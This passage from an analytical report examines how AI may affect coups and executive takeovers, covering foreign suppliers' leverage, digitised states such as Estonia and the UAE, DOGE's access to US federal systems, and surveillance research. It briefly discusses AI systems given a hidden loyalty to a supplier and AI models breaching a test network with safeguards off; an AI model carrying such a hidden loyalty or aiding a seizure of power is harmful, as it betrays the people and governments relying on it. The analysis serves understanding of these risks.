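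The closest evidence on protection is Adam Casey's *The Durability of Client Regimes* (2020), which covers autocracies with a foreign patron after the Second World War. Soviet support was associated with a lower risk of collapse, while support from the United States, Britain or France was not. Casey attributes the difference to what the patrons did inside their clients' armies. The Soviet Union pressed its clients to adopt strict methods of preventing coups, while Western patrons left their clients more exposed to their own officers. The Soviet Union may also have chosen sturdier clients, and a comparison of this kind cannot fully rule that out.

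If Casey is right, a foreign patron protects a ruler more by helping him watch and divide his officers than by giving him money and weapons. AI could do that work, and the patron would need fewer advisers than the Soviet Union had to send.

### A supplier's leverage

A sponsor that runs an AI system for a client can withdraw it, watch through it or change whom it serves.

A supplier's simplest form of leverage is withdrawing service. Segal warns that technology companies could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute over taxes or regulation. In June 2026, Anthropic suddenly disabled two models for everyone in response to an American order about foreign nationals. Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit in September 2025, after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's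 cloud. The threat is much weaker against a customer that can find another supplier, and the Israeli unit had reportedly moved the data elsewhere by the time Microsoft acted. A fragile state with few engineers and one patron might take months to switch.

A supplier can also watch its client. In 2018, Le Monde reported that computers at the African Union's headquarters, which China had built and equipped, had been sending data to Shanghai every night for years. China denied the report. A system that manages an army's communications or deployments could reveal even more to its operator, including which officers were talking to one another before a coup.

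The most dangerous power would be changing whom a system serves, because the supplier could build in a secret loyalty before the client switched the system on. There is no documented case of this with AI, but governments have done something similar with other equipment. From 1970, American and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. They rigged the machines so that they could read customers' messages, and few of the governments that bought them found out for decades. The machines only leaked information, though. To decide a coup, a supplier would need control over systems that act, such as weapons, or over the communications that carry soldiers' orders.

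Rulers have long depended on foreign troops, which carries some of the same risks. French soldiers put President Léon M'ba of Gabon back in office in 1964, two days after his own army overthrew him. Such troops can also stay out of a coup, as French and American forces did in Niger in 2023. A ruler can at least count foreign troops, keep them away from the palace and see when they leave, but he may have no way to tell whether an update has changed the software that runs his drones.

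Troops have a large advantage over software for a ruler in trouble because they can retake an airport. An AI system can do so only if it controls enough weapons on the spot. But deploying foreign troops risks lives and takes up the sponsor's attention, so the sponsor has reason to send few. Software is cheaper to provide to many clients at once, and the sponsor can more easily deny providing it.

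Clients can reduce a supplier's leverage by having several suppliers. The Egmont Institute expects Niger to draw closer to Algeria as well as Russia, and thinks it may ask Turkey for more drones to protect the regime. Clients can also run an open-weight model on their own computers, so that nobody can switch it off from abroad. The model could still have a hidden loyalty from its training, and a fragile state would have few people able to look for one.

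### Why suppliers usually prefer the ruler they have

Most suppliers do not want a coup against their customer, because a new ruler may cancel contracts and a failed plot may get the supplier expelled. Wassim Nasr, a researcher at the Soufan Center, told ABC News that Africa Corps' first priority in the Sahel is to keep regimes in power, and that fighting jihadists comes second. Another analyst, Beverly Ochieng, pointed out that Russia's security and economic deals in the region depend heavily on the current leaders.

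This preference is least certain when a ruler tries to become less dependent on the sponsor. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the current ruler is worth 10 to the sponsor, a successful coup would install one worth 12, and a failed coup would leave the sponsor with 2. If p is the chance of success, backing the coup is worth 12p + 2(1 − p), which exceeds 10 only if p is above 80 percent. But if the ruler starts dealing with a rival power and is then worth only 5, the sponsor gains from backing any coup with more than a 30 percent chance of success. A sponsor that runs the ruler's security systems could also raise that chance by switching them off at the right moment.

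A sponsor may also fail to control its own people. In June 2023, Wagner's leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, sent his men towards Moscow in a revolt against Russia's military leadership. If a contractor like Wagner ran an AI system for a weak state, both that state and the sponsor would have to trust whoever held the system's passwords.

Despite these exceptions, foreign help usually goes to the person already in office. In Niger it made the next coup attempt less likely to succeed, but not less likely to happen. Janes, a defence intelligence company, expects officers to try again in the medium to long term because the government has done nothing to improve morale. It thinks the guard's loyalty and the Russian intervention reduce their chances of success. Steptoe considers an overthrow highly unlikely in the next year or two if Russian help continues.

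In fragile states, a foreign-backed executive takeover seems a more plausible early use of advanced AI than a coup by junior officers. Open-weight models can reach junior officers within months, but the people, data and equipment that would make those models useful in a fight are more likely to come from a foreign sponsor, and most sponsors side with the ruler. A ruler with that support can more safely remove the remaining checks on his power. In Niger, Tiani has already made himself president until 2030 without an election, and political parties no longer legally exist.

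## Whether highly digitised governments are easier to seize

The mutineers in Niger attacked a palace, a broadcaster and an airport, much as plotters elsewhere have done for decades. A highly digitised government also has a few computer systems worth controlling, which many agencies share to identify citizens, pay salaries, keep records and send orders. People disagree about whether relying on these systems makes the government easier or harder to seize.

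Highly digitised governments may be easier to seize because a small group has fewer points to control. In a hypothetical example, plotters need to control the payments of ten ministries. If each ministry has its own payment office, and the plotters have an independent 60 percent chance of winning over each one, their chance of controlling all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. If the ministries instead share one much better guarded system, which the plotters have only a 10 percent chance of controlling, they are still more than sixteen times as likely to succeed.

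AI would add to this worry if it ran the shared systems and was loyal only to one leader. Forethought warns that strikes might then achieve little, because the software would keep doing the strikers' work.

Digitisation could make a government harder to seize because computers can enforce rules that paper-based offices rely on staff to follow. A system can record who did what, give each official only the permissions the job needs, and restore the correct records after someone alters them. If a change to payments needed approval from three agencies, and plotters had an independent 30 percent chance of getting each approval, they would get all three only 2.7 percent of the time. But the chances would not be independent if the president appointed the heads of all three agencies, and a president plotting a coup might not need to persuade any of them.

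### How Estonia's digital state works

Estonia, a country of about 1.4 million people, has run much of its government this way for more than twenty years. Since 2002 it has issued identity cards with a chip that holds secret cryptographic keys. The holder enters one PIN to prove who they are and another to sign a document, and the law treats the digital signature like a handwritten one. Estonians use their digital identities to file taxes, collect prescriptions and vote. In the 2023 parliamentary election, just over half of voters cast their ballots online.

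Estonia's tax office, health system and population register each keep their own records instead of sharing a single database of citizens. They exchange data through X-Road, which the government launched in 2001. If a police officer needs to check a car's insurance, the police computer signs and encrypts a request and sends it directly to the agency that holds the record. That agency's server checks whether the police are allowed to make the request, then sends back the answer. Both sides keep a signed and time-stamped record of the exchange. The central part of X-Road keeps a list of the members and how to verify them, but the data does not pass through it.

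Estonian citizens can use a tool on the state's website to see which agencies have looked at their data and when, though the tool does not cover every database and investigators can hide some searches. Estonia also uses a technique to detect tampering with certain logs. A computer calculates a short code from the log, and an outside party keeps or publishes the code. If someone later changes the log, a code calculated from the changed version will not match the original.

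Logs deter misuse only if somebody reads them and can punish the offender. In 2025, Estonia's Chancellor of Justice, an independent legal watchdog, found that agencies had been getting people's bank records through one state system without a sound legal basis. The technology had worked as designed, but the permissions were too broad.

Estonia keeps copies of about ten essential databases in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, including the population and land registers, the treasury's records and the official text of the laws. Under a 2017 agreement, Luxembourg's officials need Estonia's permission to enter the server room, as they would to enter an embassy. Estonia designed this mainly to keep the state running after an invasion or a disaster. It would also help after a coup, because an authentic copy of the land register would survive even if the plotters altered or destroyed the one in Tallinn.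 But the copies belong to the Estonian government, so if two groups claimed to be that government, Luxembourg would have to decide which of them could use the server room.

A flaw in the identity cards showed how much power a shared system can concentrate. In 2017, researchers abroad discovered that an attacker could work out the secret keys on about 750,000 cards, held by more than half the country, because they all used the same faulty chip. In November, the government suspended the affected cards' digital functions until their holders updated them. It had good reason to do so, and many people could use a phone-based identity in the meantime, but it had still been able to disable that many digital identities in a night.

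Nobody has tried to seize power in Estonia since it built these systems, so they are untested in a coup. The country had an executive takeover in 1934, when Konstantin Päts, the head of government, declared a state of emergency with the support of the army's commander and postponed elections. X-Road would make it difficult for a rogue official to copy or change records unnoticed, but a head of government whom every agency obeyed could order each one to grant the permissions needed to access its records.

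### What concentrates control and what disperses it

Whether a government is digital therefore matters less than who can change its systems and who can stop them. The table applies this to the main parts of a digital state. Its entries are judgements based on Estonia's design and ordinary security practice.

| Part of the system | Control is concentrated if | Control is dispersed if |
|---|---|---|
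| Identity | One office can suspend anyone's identity on its own | A second body must agree, and people have another way to prove who they are |
| Records | One team can read and alter a central database | Each agency keeps its own records and answers only specific requests |
| Payments | One official can stop or redirect money | Different people propose, approve and send payments |
| Communications | All orders pass through one network with one administrator | Agencies have separate channels and can confirm an order another way |
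| Logs | The officials whose actions they record can delete them | Courts, auditors and citizens can read copies |
| Backups | The same office runs the system and holds the copies | An independent body holds the copies and can restore them |
| Suppliers | One company's software does everything | Several suppliers compete, and agencies can replace any of them |

Some of these protections conflict with efficiency. Separate databases cost more to run and make fraud harder to spot, so governments keep trying to merge them. Estonia's compromise also concentrates control in one respect, because its agencies may not build a second database of facts that another agency already collects. A false entry in the population register would therefore spread to everyone who relied on it.

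### AI agents in government

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan for using AI in digitised government systems. In April 2026, its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years. Agentic AI carries out a series of actions without asking a person at each step. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the aim includes "autonomous execution and decision-making", and the government will judge ministers partly on how quickly they adopt it.

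Most of this was still a plan in early December 2026. The main working example is Abu Dhabi's TAMM app, which offers more than 1,000 government services. Its AutoGov feature renews licences, pays bills and books routine health appointments for residents who choose to use it (Rashid, 2026, *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services*).

| System | Status in early December 2026 | What it does or is meant to do |
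|---|---|---|
| AutoGov, Abu Dhabi | Working since October 2025 | Handles routine renewals, payments and bookings |
| AI adviser to the federal Cabinet | Launched in September 2026 | Supports ministers' decisions |
| Food-import checks, Abu Dhabi | Pilot with OpenAI | Helps to check applications, while officials make the final decision |
| FedAI | Approved in November, with 17 partners named | Gives federal bodies shared access to AI models and tools |
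| Mira | Announced, to start in March 2027 | Handles requests to all federal services by the end of 2027 |
| AI agents in half of government | Target for 2028 | Carry out tasks and manage processes |

*Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) reports the adviser's launch, and *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (Free Press Journal, 2026) describes the food-import pilot. None of the working systems gives AI authority over police, courts or soldiers, and a plotter would gain little from being able to renew car registrations.

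The plans for 2027 matter more because they would bring many services together. *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027* (Saseendran, 2026) reports that Mira will draw on information held across government and prepare residents' documents for them, starting with services such as residency, passports, health and education. It is to be the exclusive platform for federal services, according to Sky News Arabia's *مجلس الوزراء برئاسة محمد بن راشد يعتمد "ميره" المساعد الشخصي الحكومي* (2026). If residents have no other way to use these services, whoever controls Mira could make it very difficult for a person to deal with the state.

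Other parts of the plan could raise or lower the risk of a seizure. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that the government intends to run at least 90 percent of its AI agents on its own secure infrastructure. This would make it harder for a foreign supplier to switch them off, but easier for one domestic office to control them. Forethought advises governments to buy critical AI from several independent providers, so having 17 partners could help, but the benefit would be small if one team set the instructions for every provider's models. The government is also training 80,000 employees to work with the agents, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*, so it does not plan to do without people.

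The UAE's rulers inherit their positions and face no elected legislature that could remove them, so there are few checks that AI agents could help a leader escape. *Abu Dhabi's AI-native government runs daily life* (Stanciuc, 2026) argues that only an absolute monarchy could have rebuilt a state like this. That may be an exaggeration, since Estonia digitised as a democracy, but an Abu Dhabi official told Rashid that visiting delegations often ask how the emirate got its departments to cooperate, and that between departments "there is no more fighting". Elsewhere, departments delay such projects by refusing to share data, and the same power to refuse can help them resist a minister who is abusing his position.

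In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as the minister responsible for public procurement, saying that it would make tenders free of corruption. That December, a court put the director and deputy director of the state agency that built Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The case concerned the officials and not the software, but replacing a minister with AI moves power to the people who build and run the system.

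It is hard to say which governments have gone furthest. The *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026*, which the research firm Public First produced for the Center for Data Innovation with Google's sponsorship, surveyed 3,335 public servants in ten countries. It scores each country on how enthusiastic its public servants are about AI, how much training they have had, whether they have suitable tools and clear permission to use them, and how far AI is part of their daily work. Saudi Arabia came first, followed by Singapore and India. The survey did not cover the UAE or Estonia.

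This index measures how civil servants experience AI, not how many decisions AI makes on its own or who can change its instructions. A country could score well because every clerk had a good chatbot. The *Government AI Readiness Index* from Oxford Insights covers far more countries (about 195) but mostly rates how well prepared governments are to use AI. A high rank in either index is therefore weak evidence that a government would be easy to seize.

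### The dispute over American federal systems

Access to existing government systems caused a major legal dispute in the United States in 2025. On 20 January, President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House team closely associated with Elon Musk, and ordered agencies to give it full access to their unclassified records and software as far as the law allowed. This was not a coup, since the sitting president had authorised it and nobody removed him, but the dispute is evidence of how quickly a small group with political backing can get into a state's systems, and of what slows it down.

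The Treasury's payment bureau sends out nearly 90% of federal payments, worth more than $5 trillion a year. A senior career official who resisted giving DOGE access left at the end of January. The Treasury then let a DOGE engineer examine the payment systems and copy some of their source code. It meant to give him read-only access, but for a short time it mistakenly gave him permission to change one database as well. The bureau checked its logs and reported that he had changed nothing. It also found that he had emailed a file of personal information without the required approval.

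Members of the team also gained access to systems at the Office of Personnel Management, which holds records on millions of current and former federal employees, and at the Social Security Administration. States, unions and other groups sued. The rulings in the table were all preliminary, so the judges were deciding who could use the systems while the cases continued.

| Records | What courts decided in 2025 |
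|---|---|
| Treasury payment systems | A New York judge blocked the team's access in February. From April, she let in individual members who had been trained and vetted |
| Personnel records | Another New York judge found in June that the agency had probably broken privacy law, and restricted access |
| Treasury, personnel and education records | A Maryland judge blocked access in March. An appeals court threw out her order in August by two votes to one |
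| Social Security records | A Maryland judge restricted access in March and April. The Supreme Court suspended the restrictions on 6 June |

Supporters describe the project as overdue modernisation. They argue that an elected president is entitled to see how the executive branch spends money, and that nobody can find fraud or duplicate payments without looking at the data. Critics say that the team bypassed privacy and security rules, and that control over payments could let a president withhold money that Congress had ordered him to spend. The second concern had some basis, because the Treasury had begun flagging some foreign-aid payments for review under a presidential order.

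This case gives some support to both claims about digital states. A few people got into very large systems within weeks, which fits the claim that shared systems are easy to control. But logs and limited permissions helped the Treasury establish what one of them had done, and judges could specify who was allowed to see which data. The judges issued those orders after the team had gained access, and higher courts loosened some of them.

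Detection could also be slow. In January 2026, the Justice Department told a court that about ten months earlier, DOGE members at Social Security had shared data through an outside server that the agency had not approved, and one had signed an agreement with a political group that wanted to overturn election results in some states. The department had found no evidence that the group received the agency's data.

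The separation between American agencies helped to slow the team down, because it had to seek access to one department after another and opponents could challenge it each time. In March 2025, Trump ordered agencies to remove "information silos" by sharing more unclassified data. That may well reduce waste, but it would also let a future group with access to one system learn much more from it.

### Disrupting a government and governing through it

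Outsiders trying to seize a highly digitised government would have to break into its computer systems. In December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The institute had switched off the models' safeguards (AI Security Institute, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

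A real ministry might still be less well protected than that network, but defenders can use similar models to repair their systems first, as the partners in Project Glasswing have done. Even a complete break-in would give an attacker control of computers, which is much less than control of a country. In September 2025, a fire at a South Korean data centre stopped 647 government systems and destroyed a store of civil servants' files that had no outside backup. The public could not use many services, some of them for weeks, but it was never in doubt who governed South Korea.

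A group can govern through a system only if people accept its orders as the government's. In March 1920, Wolfgang Kapp and rebel troops occupied Berlin's government district, but the central bank refused to pay him without an authorised signature, senior civil servants would not work for him, and a general strike shut down the city. His government collapsed within five days.

A digital payment system would have enforced the signature requirement more strictly than Kapp's bankers, rejecting any request without a valid key, however many soldiers were in the room. But it would have accepted a request with a valid key from an official held at gunpoint, or from a finance minister whom Kapp had appointed that morning. The bankers could consider whether Kapp was entitled to the money at all. AI agents approving payments would check this only if someone had designed them to.

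Even if intruders redirected government payments, commercial banks could refuse or reverse suspicious transfers, foreign governments could freeze the state's assets, and courts could declare the orders void. Staff who realised that intruders were running a system could disconnect it and go back to paper. If a hacker ordered tax inspectors to arrest a judge, the order would probably fail and reveal the break-in.

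Refusing to cooperate does not always defeat people who have enough force. After Myanmar's army took power in 2021, doctors, teachers, railway workers and bank staff went on strike, and parts of the government and the economy stopped. The army did not give up, and in the civil war that followed it lost control of much of the country. It held the ministries in the capital but could not use them to govern everywhere.

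A sitting leader has a large advantage over hackers and rebels because officials and banks already treat his orders as valid until a court rules otherwise. In February 2022, Canada's government used emergency powers against protesters who had blocked the centre of Ottawa, and banks froze more than 200 accounts within days. Almost two years later, a federal court ruled that using those powers had been unreasonable. The elected government was responding to a real disruption, and it gave up the powers after nine days. A leader attempting an executive takeover could use the same delay between an order and a ruling to freeze opponents' accounts during an election, which would keep them from paying staff or lawyers.

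Whoever controls shared systems can use them to withhold a passport, a pension or a permit without sending an official to visit anyone, but cannot use them to clear a square or make a parliament vote. South Korea ranked fourth in the United Nations' 2024 survey of digital government, yet Yoon still had to send soldiers into the National Assembly that December. Citizens are most exposed to withholding where one system is the only way to get what they need, which is a good reason to keep in-person counters, paper forms and a second way to prove one's identity.

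## Whether AI helps rulers more than their challengers

If AI mainly strengthens people already in office, military coups should become rarer and executive takeovers easier. If it mainly helps their challengers, weak governments should fall more often.

Plotters have to keep a coup secret until it starts and then win over enough of the army, so AI that exposes plots or replaces wavering soldiers helps the ruler. In an executive takeover, a leader has to overcome courts, opposition parties and protesters, and can use many of the same tools against them. The effect is less uniform when challengers use AI, because a challenger may be a colonel who wants to break the law or an opposition party that wants to uphold it.

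| Kind of state | If AI mainly helps rulers | If AI mainly helps challengers |
|---|---|---|
| Consolidated democracy | Coups stay very rare, but executive takeovers become easier | Opposition parties, courts and the press resist takeovers better, and coups stay rare while soldiers expect one another to be loyal |
| Single-party autocracy | The leader depends less on party colleagues, who find it harder to remove him | Protests and plots by insiders become more common, and so do purges |
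| Fragile state | Fewer coups succeed, and presidents and juntas last longer | Governments fall more often, including those that took power in a coup |

The main reason to expect rulers to gain more from AI is that it could do surveillance work that used to take many people. East Germany's security police, the Stasi, had roughly one spy for every 66 citizens. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI greatly reduces the money and labour that mass surveillance requires, and that digital methods of control are spreading in the United States and Western Europe too. Rulers also already have databases, budgets and legal powers. Challengers, however, have the advantage of surprise and need only one attempt to succeed.

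### Facial recognition and protest in China

Most of the evidence on which side AI helps more is about protests, and the most detailed comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether local unrest leads the police to buy facial recognition, and whether those purchases reduce unrest. They used GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports, to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost three million government contracts for purchases from China's 7,837 facial-recognition companies, and found about 28,000 by the police and other public security agencies.

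Prefectures, the level of government below provinces, bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it typically varied), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at unrest that depended on the weather. A thunderstorm can keep people off the streets but has no obvious effect on police contracts. If purchases also follow this kind of unrest, the unrest is probably causing them. This method produced a larger estimated effect of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

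It is harder to tell whether the technology worked, because places with more unrest buy more of it, and a simple comparison could make facial recognition look like a cause of protest. The study instead measured how much unrest increased when the weather favoured it, and found a smaller increase where the police already had more facial recognition. Each extra standard deviation of past purchases cut the weather's effect by about a quarter. Combined purchases of facial recognition and high-resolution cameras cut it by half or more. AI purchases by bodies such as banks, hospitals and schools made no clear difference, which is evidence against the explanation that places with more police facial recognition were simply better governed.

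The estimate of a quarter is imprecise. Its margin of error runs from almost no effect to a reduction of about half.

Police forces that bought facial recognition hired fewer people a year later, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This suggests that AI was already replacing some of the people a government needs to control the public. Companies that won police contracts after unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, including products for ordinary businesses. A government that buys AI for repression may therefore improve its access to advanced AI.

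Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Their data on unrest come from GDELT, which relies on news reports, and China censors the news. However, the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, and censors probably treat these differently. The study covers only facial recognition before 2021, and it measures local unrest, not plots by officials or officers.

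Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that recorded dissent in China kept rising as surveillance expanded, and that protests against Covid lockdowns spread across the country in 2022. Surveillance can prevent some protests even while the total rises. If people in a city had enough grievances for 100 protests one year and 160 the next, and new cameras prevented a quarter of the second year's protests, there would still be 120. Cameras also do nothing about unpaid wages or demolished homes, and Carrozza and colleagues suggest that people who know the state is watching them may trust it less and become more discontented.

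### Digital repression and the survival of autocracies

Outside China, there is fairly good evidence that digital tools reduce protest, but only weak evidence that they keep regimes in power. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) combined expert ratings of six practices into one index: censoring, monitoring and shutting down social media; filtering and shutting down the internet; and creating state-controlled social media. None of these requires AI, though AI can make several of them cheaper.

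When an autocracy's digital repression score rose by one unit, slightly more than a standard deviation, its chance of having at least one protest the following year fell by four to six percentage points, compared with an average chance of 58 percent. Governments that increased digital repression also used more torture and political killing. Frantz and colleagues conclude that digital tools help governments choose targets for violence rather than replacing the violence.

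Cambodia shows how difficult it is to separate the effects of digital repression from those of violence. After a disputed election in 2013, the government temporarily blocked Facebook, closed internet cafés in one province and set up a "Cyber War Team" to monitor its critics online. Protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017. But the government had also attacked protesters, which could explain much of the decline.

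Frantz and colleagues compared autocracies with one another and found that those scoring one unit higher on digital repression had a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower. The average yearly risk was 3.7 percent. If digital repression caused the whole difference, it would reduce the risk over ten years from 31 to 22 percent. But when they compared each autocracy with itself over time, the effect was close to zero. The difference between autocracies was also not statistically significant under two other standard methods.

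A likely explanation is that regimes with a strong party or a rich state last longer and also censor more. But there were only 41 collapses between 2001 and 2017, so a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected.

The same research suggests that protests have become a greater danger to autocracies than coups. Of the autocratic regimes that fell between 1946 and 2000, coups ended about a third and protests 16 percent. Between 2001 and 2017, coups ended only 9 percent and protests 23 percent. If so, tools that control crowds address the main threat to an autocracy. But these figures cover only the fall of regimes, so they exclude coups that replace the ruler and leave the ruling group in place. Svolik's figures for leaders show that insiders have been the greater danger to them. The data also stop before the coups of the 2020s.

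Yoo and Moon (2025), in *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses*, examined 81 autocracies between 2000 and 2014 and found that rulers who used more online disinformation were more likely to stay in office. They argue that disinformation helps rulers justify purges and keeps rival elites from organising. This evidence bears more directly on coups, but rulers can stay in office for many reasons, and the data end before governments had modern AI.

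*Digital Repression Index (updated 2024 data)* (Feldstein, 2025) extends measures of digital repression to 2024. Researchers could use it to repeat the survival tests on years that include both chatbots and the recent coups.

### Controlling protest and controlling elites

Protesters usually have to reach strangers, often online or in public, where cameras and software can detect them. Officers planning a coup may already know and trust one another. They can talk in person, and generals have good reason to meet one another. A ruler can learn very little about what they discuss from facial recognition in the street.

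Plotters are also rare, which makes them hard to pick out. Suppose ten of an army's 10,000 officers are planning a coup, and an AI system flags 90 percent of plotters and 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag nine plotters and about 100 innocent officers. A ruler who dismissed all of them would lose many loyal officers and give the rest a reason to fear him.

Greitens argues in *Dictators and Their Secret Police* that an autocrat must choose between security forces designed to manage the public and forces designed to prevent a coup. Rival agencies with narrow recruitment find it hard to conspire together, but also hard to cooperate against a national protest movement. AI might ease this dilemma by letting a ruler control crowds without building a large, united police force.

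The risks of uprisings and coups also affect each other. In Madagascar in 2025, mass protests gave soldiers an opportunity to take power, so a government that prevents protests may also prevent some coups. But fear of an uprising can keep a regime's leading figures united. If AI removed that fear, they might feel freer to fight among themselves.

### Surveillance and coup attempts

There is almost no direct evidence on whether AI surveillance reduces coup attempts. The closest evidence concerns human spies. *The Shield & Sword of the State?* (Choulis 2021), a doctoral thesis, compared autocracies with and without secret police between 1950 and 2010. Coup attempts occurred in 6.1 percent of country-years overall. After accounting for differences such as income and military spending, the thesis found that the yearly risk of an attempt was 2.7 to 4.4 percentage points lower in autocracies with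 secret police.

Choulis thinks secret police prevent coups by catching plotters early. In 1973, informants for Greece's military police exposed a plot by naval officers before it began. In 1996, Saddam Hussein's agents infiltrated a CIA-backed plot in Iraq and captured one of its satellite communication sets. By contrast, Choulis found no clear link between the number of coup attempts and rival armed forces such as presidential guards, which have to fight a coup once it starts.

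If AI could do the work of informers, many more rulers could have this protection. Romania's secret police had around 450,000 informers in 1989, a network that few fragile states could build. Carrozza and colleagues expect AI to help established autocracies less than governments that are becoming more autocratic, because the latter can buy surveillance systems from abroad instead of spending decades building their own.

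It is unclear how far the thesis applies to AI. Choulis's definition of secret police includes torture and arbitrary arrest, so officers may have feared the violence more than the surveillance. An informer in an officers' mess can also hear conversations that no phone or camera picks up. Regimes able to build a secret police may have been safer for other reasons, though the result held up in several tests for such reasons.

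Choulis, Escribà-Folch and Mehrl (2024), in *Preventing Dissent*, found that dictatorships with secret police also had fewer protests. One agency may therefore be able to reduce the risk of both coups and protests, which makes Greitens's dilemma look less strict.

AI could also let plotters recruit fewer people, but better surveillance could cancel that gain. If surveillance doubled each recruit's chance of exposing the plot from 3 to 6 percent, a plot with ten recruits would face the same 46 percent risk of exposure as one with twenty did before. A government that cannot monitor its own army would not get this benefit, so the same advances in AI could favour rulers in China and plotters in a fragile state.

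### The power of the surveillance agency

An agency that can expose plotters also learns much about the ruler's allies. It decides which warnings reach the ruler, so its chief could hide the evidence of his own plot. In 1964, the head of the KGB controlled Khrushchev's telephones while helping to remove him from power.

Choulis argues that secret police seldom betray a ruler because they tend to recruit people with poor prospects elsewhere, who can expect punishment if the regime falls. His coup data cover attempts by anyone inside the state, including the secret police, so on average the protection they gave rulers seems to have outweighed the danger they posed.

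AI may weaken this source of loyalty. In China, police forces that bought facial recognition shifted hiring towards more skilled work, and people who can run AI systems often have good career options outside the police. A few administrators could also suppress a warning that hundreds of informers might once have passed on by different routes. But if AI became easy enough to run, a ruler could staff the agency with loyalists who had no special skills.

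A ruler could give several agencies their own surveillance systems so that each could check the others. This would make it harder for any one agency to hide a plot, but it would also give rival factions better tools for spying on and discrediting one another. The result might be fewer coups but worse infighting.

Leaders are already targets of digital spying. Brookings' *How digital espionage tools exacerbate authoritarianism across Africa* lists South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, and Morocco's King Mohammed VI among the reported targets of Pegasus, commercial phone spyware. The reports covered international espionage as well as domestic surveillance, so they are not evidence that either man's own security service was plotting against him.

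### The J-curve

Ian Bremmer, the founder of the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, argued in a commentary for Project Syndicate that AI is likely to destabilise both very closed and very open societies.

Bremmer (2025), in *Can democracy survive AI?*, starts from a roughly J-shaped curve he had sketched two decades earlier, which plots a country's stability against its openness. A tightly closed autocracy is stable. If it begins to open, its stability falls, and it becomes stable again only if it develops into a mature democracy.

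Bremmer predicts that AI will change the curve in two stages. At first, both very closed and very open societies will become more fragile, so the curve will flatten into a shallow U. Later, as AI improves and fewer people control the best models, it will strengthen autocracies and weaken democracies, making closed societies the more stable ones. The claim that AI harms both extremes therefore applies only to the first stage, and he expects AI to help rulers in the long term.

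The essay says little about why closed societies would become more fragile at first. One possible reason is that citizens would gain access to models the state does not control. Another is that AI could put many people out of work in countries where they cannot vote the government out. But in the available statistics, autocracies with more digital repression or with secret police have tended to be more stable. That evidence mostly predates modern AI, so it makes an initial rise in fragility doubtful without ruling it out.

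The curve also combines several outcomes under "stability", which could mean that a leader stays in office, that a regime survives or that a country remains a democracy. An executive takeover can keep the same leader in office while making the country less open. On Bremmer's graph, such a country would move left along the curve and might look stable again once the takeover was complete. In 2025, for example, V-Dem recorded a sharp decline in American democracy while the elected president remained securely in power. A forecast of coups and takeovers has to separate these outcomes.

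Openness is also a poor measure of how strong a country's institutions are. Two countries with equally free media and elections may have very different courts and armies, and older, richer democracies have been much safer from coups than new, poor ones. The J-curve accounts for this only through the label "mature" for some democracies.

Carrozza and colleagues offer a different reason to expect a flatter curve. If AI helps governments between democracy and autocracy more than it helps established autocracies, rulers in the middle of the curve would become more secure, and that part of the curve would rise. Autocracy would then last longer in countries that are only partly democratic. Bremmer instead expects the ends of the curve to fall, which would mean more instability in places like China and the United States.

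Bremmer's second stage also depends on closed models staying ahead. He thinks democracies can avoid it only if decentralised, open-source AI wins out. By late 2026, the best open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones, so the concentration of control he feared was far from complete. But rulers can use open-weight models too, and downloading one does not give challengers control of the government's cameras, records and police.

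## Coup forecasting models and how to add AI to them

Bremmer's curve suggests which societies might become less stable, but it doesn't give probabilities. Coup forecasters estimate the probability of a coup in each country. None of the models described below includes a measure of AI, so they can't directly predict where an AI-enabled coup would come first. But they estimate the existing risk that AI would add to, and they help show how large AI's effect would have to be before coups became as likely in safe countries as in coup-prone ones.

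### How a coup forecast is built

A forecaster starts with a table that has one row for each country in each year or month. One column records whether a coup attempt happened in that period. The others hold predictors, which are facts about the country from the previous period, such as its income or how long ago it last had a coup. The forecaster uses a statistical model to find combinations of predictors that tended to come before coup attempts, then enters the latest figures to estimate the risk of an attempt in the next period. Predictive Heuristics, a political-forecasting website, fitted its models to data from 1960 to 2018, then used 2019 figures to estimate each country's risk in 2020.

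Monthly data make the order of events clearer. If a country became less democratic in the same year as a coup, yearly data may not show which happened first. Gassebner and colleagues used monthly data partly for this reason. But statistics such as national income are often published only once a year, and copying each figure into twelve monthly rows adds no information.

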